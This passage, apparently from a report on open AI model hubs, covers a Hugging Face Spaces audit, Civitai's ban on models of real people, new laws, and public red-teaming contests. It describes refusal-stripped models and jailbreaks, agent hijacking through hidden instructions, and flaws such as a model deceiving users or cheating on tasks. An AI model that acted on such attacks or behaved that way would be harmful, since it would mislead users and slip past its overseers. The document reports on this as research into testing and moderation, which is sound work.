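Outsiders can't tell how typical this was, because Hugging Face doesn't seem to publish how many reports it receives, how many models it removes, or how long it takes. The closest substitute is its *Takedown notices*, a list of formal requests. One copy contains 15 notices, dated from June 2022 to July 2024. Most came from companies or groups protecting their rights, including the New York Times, the Pokémon Company and Meta, whose notice about LLaMA arrived days after the leak. Three appear under the name of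 a voice-cloning program, with file names that mention Xi Jinping or Winnie the Pooh, critics' nickname for him.

Hugging Face staff were still updating the list in May 2026, so it is probably longer now. Even an up-to-date list would mostly show how the company responds to lawyers, and assessing its response to victims would require figures on ordinary reports.

### The 2026 audit of Spaces

In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of Hugging Face that focused on Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) looked for safeguards in the Spaces' code, tested the models behind some Spaces, and recorded what users asked for.

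For the code review, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. They used the language model GLM-5.2 to review the code of those that produced images or video and determine whether the author had added any moderation. Only 3 percent of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. Most of the Spaces that checked their output used Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

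The other 97 percent would not necessarily undress someone. A Space may run a model that can't produce nudity, or send requests to a company that filters them on its own servers, and neither protection would appear as a check in the Space's code. GLM-5.2 may also have misread some of the code.

The researchers therefore tested nine leading models behind the image-editing Spaces ranked highest by default on Hugging Face. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and the same plainly worded request to undress the person. Seven complied. By contrast, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

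Nine models can't represent the whole hub, but they powered the Spaces that visitors were most likely to see first. The researchers didn't try cleverer requests, which might have worked on the other two models. Compliance doesn't show that anyone built these models for abuse, because a general editor that changes clothes on request will often remove them unless its developer has prevented this.

To find out what people wanted, Bouchaud and Semenzin ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. The Spaces logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They classified the requests with Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, and checked a sample by hand.

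Of these requests, 73 percent were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, which is about 655 requests, or three in five of all requests. Of the people in those pictures, 95 percent were women. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7 percent, targeted a minor.

Recognisable people such as celebrities accounted for only 3.6 percent of requests, so a filter that protected famous faces would have stopped very few requests. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

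Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 percent as a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. The share is probably higher at Spaces that are advertised that way, but it could well be lower at an ordinary image editor. People who want to remove a background have plenty of other tools, while people whose requests ChatGPT has refused have a reason to try every new Space.

The error message may also have inflated the share of sexual requests. People making these requests may have been more likely to reword them and try again, and each new wording would have counted as a separate request. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they couldn't tell how many people made the 1,081 requests.

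The researchers logged only their own Spaces, so their figures don't measure how many such images people make across Hugging Face. The audit also did not cover private or gated Spaces. But the experiment did show that image editors with no sexual branding attracted hundreds of requests to undress people within a week. Anyone who puts up a similar Space without a filter will probably get some too.

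AI Forensics sent Hugging Face its findings before publication and took some of the company's feedback into account. After the audit came out, France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced any new safeguards for Spaces in response, though it may have improved its detection without saying so. As of October 21, ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the content policy since it began archiving the page. The policy already prohibited these images, but the company lacked a way to enforce it.

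On August 5, AI Forensics reported a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images. Its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a trial on Hugging Face in which the prototype identified Spaces that could produce them.

A hub that adopted this kind of tool would need people to check the results. Suppose it tested 20,000 Spaces, 2,000 of which could digitally undress someone in a photo, and the tool caught 90 percent of those but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 1,800 Spaces correctly and 900 incorrectly. The hub would also have to vary the test pictures, or a dishonest owner could program a Space to recognise them and refuse.

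Deleting every Space that failed would be excessive, since seven of the nine leading models might fail. The hub could instead require owners to add a filter and then retest the Spaces. Under this rule, a general image editor could stay up, and staff wouldn't have to guess its maker's intentions.

### The cyberattack model that Hugging Face removed

The uploader's intent was harder to ignore in October 2026, when Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that had its refusals removed and had been marketed by its uploader for cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same person still had several altered models on the hub, including another version of GLM-5.3 that anyone could download after accepting its conditions.

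Other people's models stayed up too, including some whose pages advertised them for attacks. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

The content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for any of these purposes. An uploader who advertises such a model for attacks has made their purpose clearer, but perhaps not clear enough, because legal security testing is also called offensive security.

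Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish a common method of removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about these models. Moderators who share his uncertainty may find it convenient to base their rule on how a model is advertised, because they can read a model's page in a minute and the rule doesn't affect researchers and writers.

An uploader can comply just by changing the model's name. If two models behave alike and the hub deletes only the one whose label openly describes what it does, users lose very little. Uploaders may also learn to write vaguer model cards, which would make the most dangerous models harder for moderators to find.

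Advertising can't fully explain the October decision, though, because other models with similar advertising stayed up. GLM-5.3's abilities can't fully explain it either, because the model supposedly tested on ransomware was also a version of GLM-5.3. Perhaps the first model was the only one anyone had reported.

Whatever the reason was, other uploaders had no way to learn from it. Visitors to GPT-4chan's page could read Hugging Face's objections and disagree with them. In October, an uploader with a similar model could see that one had disappeared but couldn't tell whether to rename their own, take it down, or carry on. A short public explanation would have taken the company little effort and shown other uploaders where the limit was.

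### Hosting a file and running a model

Deleting a model from a hub makes it harder to find, even when copies survive elsewhere. People can come across a model on Hugging Face by browsing a category or sorting by popularity. After it is deleted, they have to know that it existed and where to look for a copy.

When a hub deletes models, a determined community can restore access to some of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an outside website for finding models that Civitai had deleted. Visitors could enter a model's name, its old address or its hash (a string of characters that identifies a file by its exact contents), and the site gave them a link to a copy on Hugging Face.

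Moderators can also keep a list of hashes of the files they have removed and automatically block any upload that matches. This would stop people who re-upload the file they downloaded, but not a careful uploader, because changing a single number in the file produces a different hash.

Removing a Space takes away more than removing a file. Running a downloaded image model requires a suitable computer and some patience with the software, while a Space needs only a browser and often provides free computing. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that a simple search on Hugging Face turned up undressing tools that ran on the company's own infrastructure. If the company shuts one down, its users have to find another service, which may charge them, or learn to run the model themselves. Some will, but casual users may give up.

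Hugging Face also has far more control over a model it runs than over a file it hosts. It handles the requests to a Space that runs on its servers, so it could check pictures before returning them, limit repeated attempts, or block a user, much as companies that offer closed models can. Checking pictures would raise privacy concerns, although an automatic filter can examine a picture without keeping it.

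Such a filter would also be harder to evade than Stable Diffusion's optional safety checker, because Hugging Face could run it on its own servers. The company could apply it to every image-editing Space and let owners turn it off only with permission, for example to edit medical photographs. People could still download the weights and run them elsewhere without the filter, but they would have to supply their own computing power.

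So far the company has tended to leave this work to the people who make the Spaces. In another discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad told an owner that they might not control how visitors used their Space, but as "the provider of the service" they were responsible for keeping it within the law and the hub's guidelines. The owner had to add guardrails against prohibited uploads, and no-mad suggested not storing all the resulting pictures. Storing fewer pictures could keep unlawful images from accumulating in the Space, but it wouldn't stop visitors from making them.

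## Pressure from payment companies and the law

Hubs mostly set their own rules, but companies and governments can push them to change those rules. In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people in the same week that its card processor dropped it. Researchers had counted these models a few months earlier, and others later searched for copies, so there is better evidence about this ban than about most.

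### Models of real people on Civitai

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected data on every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four fifths were tagged as LoRAs, which can be trained on as few as 20 pictures of a person, so the subject doesn't have to be famous. More than 1,000 of the models had tags mentioning Instagram, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

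The study's finding that 96 percent of models depict women comes from a different sample, although it is often quoted as describing these models. Hawkins and his colleagues took 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with very few downloads, and judged from names and descriptions which ones depicted an identifiable person. About 2,080 did, and 96 percent of those depicted women. The figure probably holds for the larger group too, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models were also of individual women.

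For ethical reasons, the researchers made no images with the models, so they had to infer each model's purpose from its page. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 percent were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2 percent were tagged "nude". These tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people and uploaders had a reason to be discreet. Some people surely downloaded the models to make ordinary portraits or jokes, but the download counts don't show how many.

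A second count supports the first. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used Civitai's own flag for models of real people instead of the uploaders' tags. They found 33,804 such adapters in data collected up to January 2025, about 15 percent of all adapters on the site.

### Paying for someone's likeness

Civitai users could also post requests, called bounties, and pay others to fulfill them in Buzz, the site's currency, which cost a dollar per 1,000. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Most were for a LoRA, which the requester could reuse.

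The researchers used a language model to find requests involving real people and checked the results by hand. They confirmed 323, or about 7 percent of all bounties. Of these, 289 involved women and 31 involved men. Only 24 were openly sexual. The true total may be higher because the language model refused to process the most explicit pictures, so the researchers had to search those requests by text alone.

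In August 2024, Civitai prohibited bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests persisted. Civitai was supposed to show a notice on these pages telling users that only non-sexual, non-commercial images were allowed. The researchers found it on 86 percent of the non-sexual requests but only 58 percent of the sexual ones. The study doesn't give separate totals for before and after the rule, so it doesn't show whether the rule reduced the number of requests.

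Rewards were small, averaging about six dollars, and all the recorded payments came to roughly $27,000, most of it for requests that didn't involve real people. Hawkins and colleagues found that users had tipped the makers of "Celebrity" models about $1,500 in total. Some requesters discussed paying people outside the official system, so the real amounts were larger. Even so, losing this trade would cost Civitai little direct revenue, although popular likenesses may have attracted users who spent money on other things.

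### How Civitai lost its card payments

Civitai had much more to lose if customers couldn't pay by card, because it sold Buzz and monthly memberships. Payment companies were uneasy about the site's sexual content.

Civitai first tried to satisfy payment processors with narrower rules. In April 2025, it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money on them.

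The April rules weren't enough to keep Civitai's card processor. On May 20, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would stop serving the site that Friday. The processor left a day early. Civitai blamed payment companies that considered AI image sites high-risk, particularly those with adult material, "even when it's legal and moderated". When some users asked why it didn't reverse the April rules, Civitai replied that specialist processors had required those changes before they would discuss taking it on.

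The ban on depicting real people followed on May 22. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the ban as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment partners, and said it had to be carried out that week. The announcement also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on non-consensual intimate images that President Trump had signed three days earlier.

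Pressure from payment companies seems to have determined the timing. The Take It Down Act deals with publishing images and doesn't require anyone to delete a model, and no legal deadline fell that week. The new laws may still have mattered indirectly by making payment companies more nervous. Bad publicity probably did too, since 404 Media had long reported on abuse at Civitai.

Tensor.Art, a hub similar to Civitai, was also affected. It announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. People who wanted to move their models there from Civitai therefore faced restrictions on both sites.

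### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them. Volunteers on the chat service Discord had started copying models earlier in May, when Civitai signalled that its rules would change. The ban sped up their work, and some of them shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a list of models that Civitai had deleted, and he looked them up on the volunteers' search site. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so about a tenth are known to have moved there.

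That tenth is a minimum, because it counts only the copies that the search site listed on one hub two months after the ban. The other nine tenths may have disappeared from public view or may be on other sites and private computers.

A tenth of the models could also account for much more than a tenth of the use. In the Oxford data of Hawkins and colleagues, the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models were 0.3 percent of the models but had almost 10 percent of the downloads. Most former users could have found what they wanted among the copies if the volunteers saved the popular models first, but many would have found nothing if the volunteers saved whatever they happened to have.

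The copies were harder to find. Most had names such as "Test model" on Hugging Face, so searching the hub for an actress's name turned up nothing. These names helped the uploaders avoid moderators but also hid the models from casual users.

As the previous section described, Hugging Face removed some of the models after journalists sent it links to them. Transformer then rechecked the same accounts and quickly found many more models clearly meant for making sexual images of celebrities and influencers. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, so Hugging Face could have found these models by checking those accounts' other uploads.

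A larger study suggests that this way of storing banned models lasted. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs and identified 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. Many were on an archive site that publishes no content policy and links to files stored elsewhere. The researchers traced some of those links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, uploaded by 424 accounts. Four fifths of the repositories holding the files had no model card or an empty one.

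Wang and colleagues report that 12 percent of the models they found were still available after their original hub had banned them. This figure doesn't measure what share of banned models survive, because a banned model that had vanished completely couldn't be in their data. Suppose researchers find 1,000 models, of which 120 had been banned by their original hub and 880 had never been banned. The banned models would be 12 percent of those found whether the hub had banned 1,000 models in total or 10,000, but the survival rate would be 12 percent in the first case and 1.2 percent in the second.

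### Before and after the ban

The best comparison would use the same search for models of real people on the same hubs in early 2025 and a year later. Nobody seems to have published one, but several figures give a rough idea.

Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people across all eight hubs in data updated to May 2026. Hawkins and colleagues had found more than 34,000 on Civitai alone. Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords and counted only models that openly advertised their purpose, so they would have missed a face model called "Test model". We therefore can't calculate a percentage fall from the two numbers, but the gap is so wide that openly labelled models of real people have very probably become much rarer.

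The study's monthly counts can't show whether people stopped uploading models of real people to Civitai. The number of new models on Civitai in the study's harmful categories barely changed, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. But Civitai's ban came late in May, and only 4 percent of the models in the whole study depicted real people, while three quarters were sexual and many others copied fictional characters. The researchers also found models through the hubs' own search pages, so anything Civitai had already deleted would be missing from both months.

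The archive grew quickly once Civitai tightened its rules in April. The next day it received a large batch of models from Civitai, which made April the busiest month in the dataset. The ban on content depicting real people came a month later, so the volunteers were evidently reacting to the April rules.

Evidence on downloads is weaker still. Downloads from Civitai's own pages must have stopped when the pages disappeared, but nobody has added up downloads of the copies. Hawkins and colleagues checked a sample of Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand and found 197 models of real people on Hugging Face, with about 78,000 downloads a month in total. Researchers could use this figure as a baseline for the monthly downloads of the 5,000 re-uploaded models, if they can still identify those models.

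### What happened on the forums

If a ban makes models harder to get, people may make fewer sexual fakes, or they may find the tools elsewhere. Two studies looked for signs of either outcome on forums where people share such images.

*Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from 4chan threads about making sexual images of real people. Users mentioned LoRAs more than any other resource, in about 5 percent of posts. They mentioned temporary file-sharing services more than twice as often as model hubs. Some experienced users directed others to private groups on Telegram and Session, an encrypted messaging service that doesn't ask for identifying information.

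Mentions of tools and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, which Medeiros and colleagues think may reflect displacement from Civitai. This is plausible, but their data begin on June 9, more than two weeks after the ban, so they can't show whether the threads were busier than before it. The rise also started two months after the ban and could have other causes.

The same study gives some evidence that obstacles matter. Users asked others to generate an image 17,702 times, and the researchers could match only 62 of those requests, or 0.4 percent, to a reply that supplied one. Their software was only moderately accurate at identifying the purpose of a post, so the true rate may be higher. Still, the forum doesn't seem to be a dependable substitute for a hub where anyone could download a finished model. People who couldn't get an image from others had to learn to make one, and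 some did. Of 71 named users who began posting images after first taking part in other ways, 40 had earlier exchanged messages with people who taught the techniques.

The second study concerns images and requests, not models. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined whether activity on three forums fell after two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for fake pornography, closed after a service provider dropped it.

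They used a method called synthetic control. For each forum, they combined the sections for other kinds of pornography into a weighted average that had closely followed the fake-image section before the events. They then used that average to estimate what would have happened in the fake-image section without the events:

gap in week t = Y(t) − Σ wⱼXⱼ(t)

Y(t) is the number of posts in the fake-image section, Xⱼ(t) is the number in another section j, and the weights wⱼ add up to one. A negative gap after the events would suggest that the events had discouraged people from posting in the fake-image section.

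Posting was mostly higher than expected. One forum's section for fakes had about 737 more posts a week than expected, and 4chan's board for adult requests had about 3,300 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, and 86 percent asked for fake sexual images of someone, often a classmate, colleague or partner. On another forum, posts in the "AI-generated" category rose, but those labelled "Fakes" or "Celebrities" did not change significantly.

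The researchers conclude that the law and the closure moved activity around without reducing it. The results make a large, immediate deterrent effect on these forums unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that either event caused the increases. AI image tools were improving quickly in 2025, so a section for AI fakes might have grown faster than other pornography anyway. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before either event. Civitai's ban also fell within the period, and its effects can't be separated from those of the law and the closure.

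The study also ended in September 2025, before the Act's rules for websites took effect, so it could test whether people were afraid of the new law but not what happens when sites have to take images down.

### What the laws cover

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required websites that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. On a hub, the removal rule could cover a sample picture on a model's page or an image in a Space's public gallery. It doesn't cover the model itself, since a file of weights isn't an image. Medeiros and colleagues point out that people who teach others to make these images or share tools for doing so aren't liable under the Act either, and some of the forum users they studied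 knew this.

The UK has moved toward banning some of the tools. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone had used it. The wording is broad enough to cover an adapter, so the offence could apply to someone who uploads one to a hub. It wouldn't apply to a general image model just because someone could misuse it, or to an adapter that reproduces an adult's face. As of July 2025, neither the UK nor the US had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, according to Transformer.

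A European Union ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images was due to apply from December 2, 2026, which is too recent for any evidence of its effects. How much of a hub's content the ban covers depends partly on the AI Act's distinction between a model and a system. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A Space that accepts a photo and returns an undressed version should qualify as a system because it has an interface. A LoRA file on its own probably doesn't, because the person who downloads it still has to add the other components.

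The person who built the Space, rather than Hugging Face, would normally be its provider under the AI Act. EU law generally protects hosting companies from liability for users' illegal content until they know about it, after which they have to act quickly. Hugging Face may find it harder to claim that protection for a Space that someone has reported, especially one that runs on Hugging Face's computers. The new ban may change very little for a re-uploaded adapter with a meaningless name.

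The AI Act can also treat people who substantially modify a general-purpose model as providers of the modified model. They may then have to document their changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data they used. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modification counts if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. People who can't find out or estimate that figure can use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold instead.

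Hardly any community derivative comes close to the threshold. Hawkins and colleagues mention a tutorial that promises to train a LoRA in 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. At 100 trillion operations a second, this takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly 1/370,000 of the threshold. Removing a language model's refusals also takes little computing. The threshold spares hobbyists paperwork meant for large companies, but it makes these duties depend on how much computing a modification uses rather than how dangerous it is, so dangerous modifications that use little computing are exempt.

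Politicians can also apply pressure without a new law. Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on July 30, 2026, two days after the AI Forensics audit of Spaces came out (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they became public, how many it had found that could make non-consensual intimate images, and how many it had removed. She wanted answers by August 20.

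According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image editors, but had said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. She asked whether it had tried either. The company's claim is more plausible for Spaces that send pictures to another firm's servers than for those that run on Hugging Face's own. But Hassan was the committee's senior minority member, and the company could legally ignore her request.

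### Payment companies and lawmakers compared

Payment companies acted much faster than legislatures. Civitai announced its ban two days after telling users that it would lose card payments, whereas the Take It Down Act gave websites a year after it became law to set up their removal process. A payment company can stop doing business with a customer without having to define an offence, debate it and give people time to comply, as a legislature must.

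Payment companies can act quickly, but their speed is less useful against people who don't need them. Civitai depended on sales to the public, and so, apparently, did Tensor.Art. The volunteers who archived Civitai's models on Hugging Face weren't being paid through Civitai's checkout, and card companies can't put pressure on people sharing models through torrents or private chat groups. Civitai itself planned to accept cryptocurrency and direct bank transfers within about a week, though it evidently thought these wouldn't replace cards.

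Money can matter to individual promoters too. Medeiros and colleagues found many people on Reddit advertising commercial undressing apps in return for free credits. Mentions of the most advertised app fell sharply after October 2025, when its owner changed the terms so that it could cancel those credits. Many of the remaining mentions were complaints from people who had lost theirs. Some promoters, however, moved to other apps.

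A law can apply to people who make no money, including an anonymous uploader, if the police can identify them and they live in a country that will prosecute. It can also apply to every hub in its territory at once, so users can't just move to another. But the laws so far mostly target images and finished systems, and much of the trade is in adapters. Pressure from payment companies got tens of thousands of adapters removed from Civitai even though no law clearly required it.

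This pressure also led Civitai to remove a lot of lawful material. Its ban applied to any depiction of a real person, "regardless of context or rating". That included politicians, fully clothed celebrities, and even fan art of film characters played by real actors, such as Indiana Jones. 404 Media found that the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people could have used for satire. The April rules had also banned fictional sexual material that is legal in many countries.

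Nobody has counted how much of what Civitai deleted was harmless, and any count would depend on the definition of harmless. Nearly all the likenesses in the bounty study were for requests without sexual pictures or wording. Most were therefore harmless if judged by their stated purpose, but almost none were if judged by what the resulting LoRA could do, because a face model can be combined with a pornographic one. A law that punishes the person who makes or publishes the sexual image avoids this problem, but it leaves the victim to discover the image first.

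Someone accused under a law can argue in court that its published definitions don't apply, while Civitai's users had only the site's account of what the payment companies wanted. But women whose likenesses were on Civitai had been waiting for the site to act since 2022, and pressure from payment companies brought about change when complaints and the site's own earlier rules hadn't.

A narrower ban would need some way to check consent. Civitai said it was working with other companies on standards for this, which might let it bring back models whose subjects had agreed. The bounty study shows why an uploader's word isn't enough. In three requests, people said they wanted a model of themselves. In a fourth, the requester said the woman in the pictures was his wife, but only after other users had questioned the request. Nobody on the site could ask her.

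## Community red-teaming and what happens to its findings

Legislatures and payment companies usually react to harm after it happens. Red-teaming, or deliberately testing a model for harmful or unsafe behaviour, can uncover a problem earlier. Companies do much of this testing in private, but outsiders also test models at hacker conferences, in online contests and on their own. The AI Forensics audit of Hugging Face Spaces was an outside test of a whole hub.

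### From a finding to a fix

Suppose a tester finds that a company's hosted chatbot invents court cases when people ask legal questions. She reports this to the company, and an employee confirms it. Engineers then retrain the model or add a filter, and every customer gets the corrected version, including those who never heard about the flaw.

Finding a flaw is easier in an open-weight model than in a closed one. A tester can download the weights, run as many prompts as her budget allows, and fine-tune the model to see what changes. She doesn't need an account that the developer could close. Researchers tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of every one, according to University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

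Getting a fix to users is hard. The developer can publish corrected weights, but copies already on private computers stay as they were. An application that fetches the model by name may get the correction if the developer replaces the files on the same page and the application isn't set to use an older version. Derivative models have their own pages and files, so they keep the flaw until somebody remakes them.

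Security researchers normally tell the developer about a flaw first and publish the details once a fix is out. That rule is harder to apply to open weights, because a published flaw may still work on old copies years after the fix. But the developer usually doesn't know who has made derivatives, so a public notice may be the only way to warn those people.

Outside testing of an open model is also more useful when it finds flaws that hurt the people running it, because they will want the fix. A lawyer who has been embarrassed by invented cases will gladly switch to a corrected model. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get forbidden answers won't, and with the weights they could remove the refusals altogether.

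### The DEF CON exercises

The first large public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Hugging Face. The 2,244 participants used a shared testing platform to try to provoke bad answers from the models on 21 topics, such as misinformation and hacking. According to ITPro Today, the organisers' report found the chatbots rather hard to trick.

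Participants won points for single examples of a model behaving badly. A single example shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is, so developers can't easily tell what to fix. The next year, the AI Village, the volunteer group behind both events, asked for proper evaluations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the 2024 event less flashy and more procedural.

This time the model was OLMo, an open-weight language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by people who helped run the event or worked at the institute, reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports in two days.

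A flaw meant behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. Judges asked whether each problem was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the model card. The card therefore had to make claims that someone could disprove. A blank limitations section, which many cards on Hugging Face have, makes no such claims. The organisers deliberately wrote an ambitious card that presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model.

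Most reports failed the first check, usually because they showed one bad answer instead of a pattern. Suppose a card says that a filter misses 2 percent of harmful requests. A tester who tries 50 requests has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one miss even if the card is right. Ten misses in 50 would be strong evidence that the card is wrong, as long as the tester hasn't left out requests that the filter caught. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so the judges could check for omissions.

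During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. So many jailbreaks arrived that by evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. The change frustrated one security engineer, but after several talks with the judges he learned to demonstrate general failures of the filter. He earned $2,350 of the $7,400 the event paid out.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The institute changed the model card to rule out legal advice. Its other documentation already did so, but participants hadn't seen it, so the change mainly brought the card into line with existing policy.

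The judges also found a mistake in the event's setup. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. Many reports therefore partly described how the organisers had connected the two models. Anyone who combines these models in an application could make the same mistake, and testing either model alone wouldn't reveal it.

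### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b

On August 5, 2025, the day it released its gpt-oss models, OpenAI opened a contest for the public to find new flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. It had already tested the larger one by fine-tuning it for harm. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reports a prize fund of $500,000 and a deadline three weeks later. OpenAI sought flaws such as deceiving users, misusing tools, leaking data, and cheating on a task to get a good score.

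Each entrant could report up to five issues. Judges from several AI labs, including OpenAI, considered how severe and widespread the harm was, whether the finding was new, and whether others could reproduce it. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) lists more than 5,900 participants, but only a little over 600 entries made the ranking. Some people worked in teams, and many others probably signed up and never finished.

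The contest ended with an online workshop where fifteen teams presented their work, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by ndurner, one of the presenters. One team had found that gpt-oss-20b could mistake a user's text for its own reasoning about its rules. The same flaw affected o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI could fix o4-mini for all its customers at once, but it could not fix the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people had been downloading since August.

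By then it was also too late for the contest to influence the release. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had commented on OpenAI's test of the larger model earlier in the summer, before the weights came out. OpenAI followed five of METR's six most urgent recommendations and about half of all seventeen. METR had a fraction of the contest's manpower, but its comments came while OpenAI could still delay or change the models.

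### Exercises in 2026

The largest recent contests have tested AI agents, which use tools and read web pages or documents on a user's behalf. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading labs. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents were reading. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 (13 percent) succeeded.

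Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, relaunched its contest site in October with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The AI Village advertised a third exercise, to run online (AI Village, *Generative Red Team 3*), but it is unclear whether it took place. No contest in 2026 seems to have matched the one on gpt-oss-20b, in which hundreds of teams examined a single open-weight model.

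### What the exercises changed

None of the three exercises has publicly led to a corrected model, which would be the clearest result. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports. Researchers could check this by repeating the tests from the accepted reports on later versions. Because newer models tend to improve anyway, it would help to compare the reported flaws with similar ones that nobody had reported.

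The best-documented change is the warning about legal advice in OLMo's model card. McGregor and colleagues think it substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat the harm done by lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings. That seems optimistic, since there is little evidence that people act on model cards, and the card for a fine-tuned version may omit the warning.

Findings can also become tests that other developers run on their own models. OpenAI promised something like this when it announced that "every new issue found can become a reusable test". More than a year after the contest, it doesn't appear to have published a test set or a report based on the entries, though it may use them internally. Some teams released their own code, so other developers can reuse parts of the work. The 2023 event produced more than 17,000 conversations. Its organisers published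 a report and, according to *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023), shared what they had learned with the White House science office and a group of members of Congress.

A third possible result is a better filter to run alongside the model. In October 2025, soon after the contest, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two fine-tunes of gpt-oss that check content against a policy the user supplies. OpenAI hasn't said that the contest influenced them. ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open safety tools, described a later hackathon where 75 people worked with these models and some tried to break them. If a filter improves after such an event, it still protects only the applications whose developers install it.

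The remaining result is publicity, and all three exercises produced a lot of it. It can attract new testers and teach them what a useful report looks like, but it doesn't make the tested model safer.

### Publicity and unpaid work

Jen Weedon, who has led red-teaming at a technology company, welcomed OpenAI's contest but worried that it could become "accountability theater". In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) asked the company to explain which findings it acted on and why. She also pointed out that the contest asked for new flaws, while well-known harms such as sexual images of children received little attention. No public report has appeared since then, which strengthens her criticism about accountability. Her criticism about well-known harms is weaker for this model because it produces only text, though text models cause familiar harms too.

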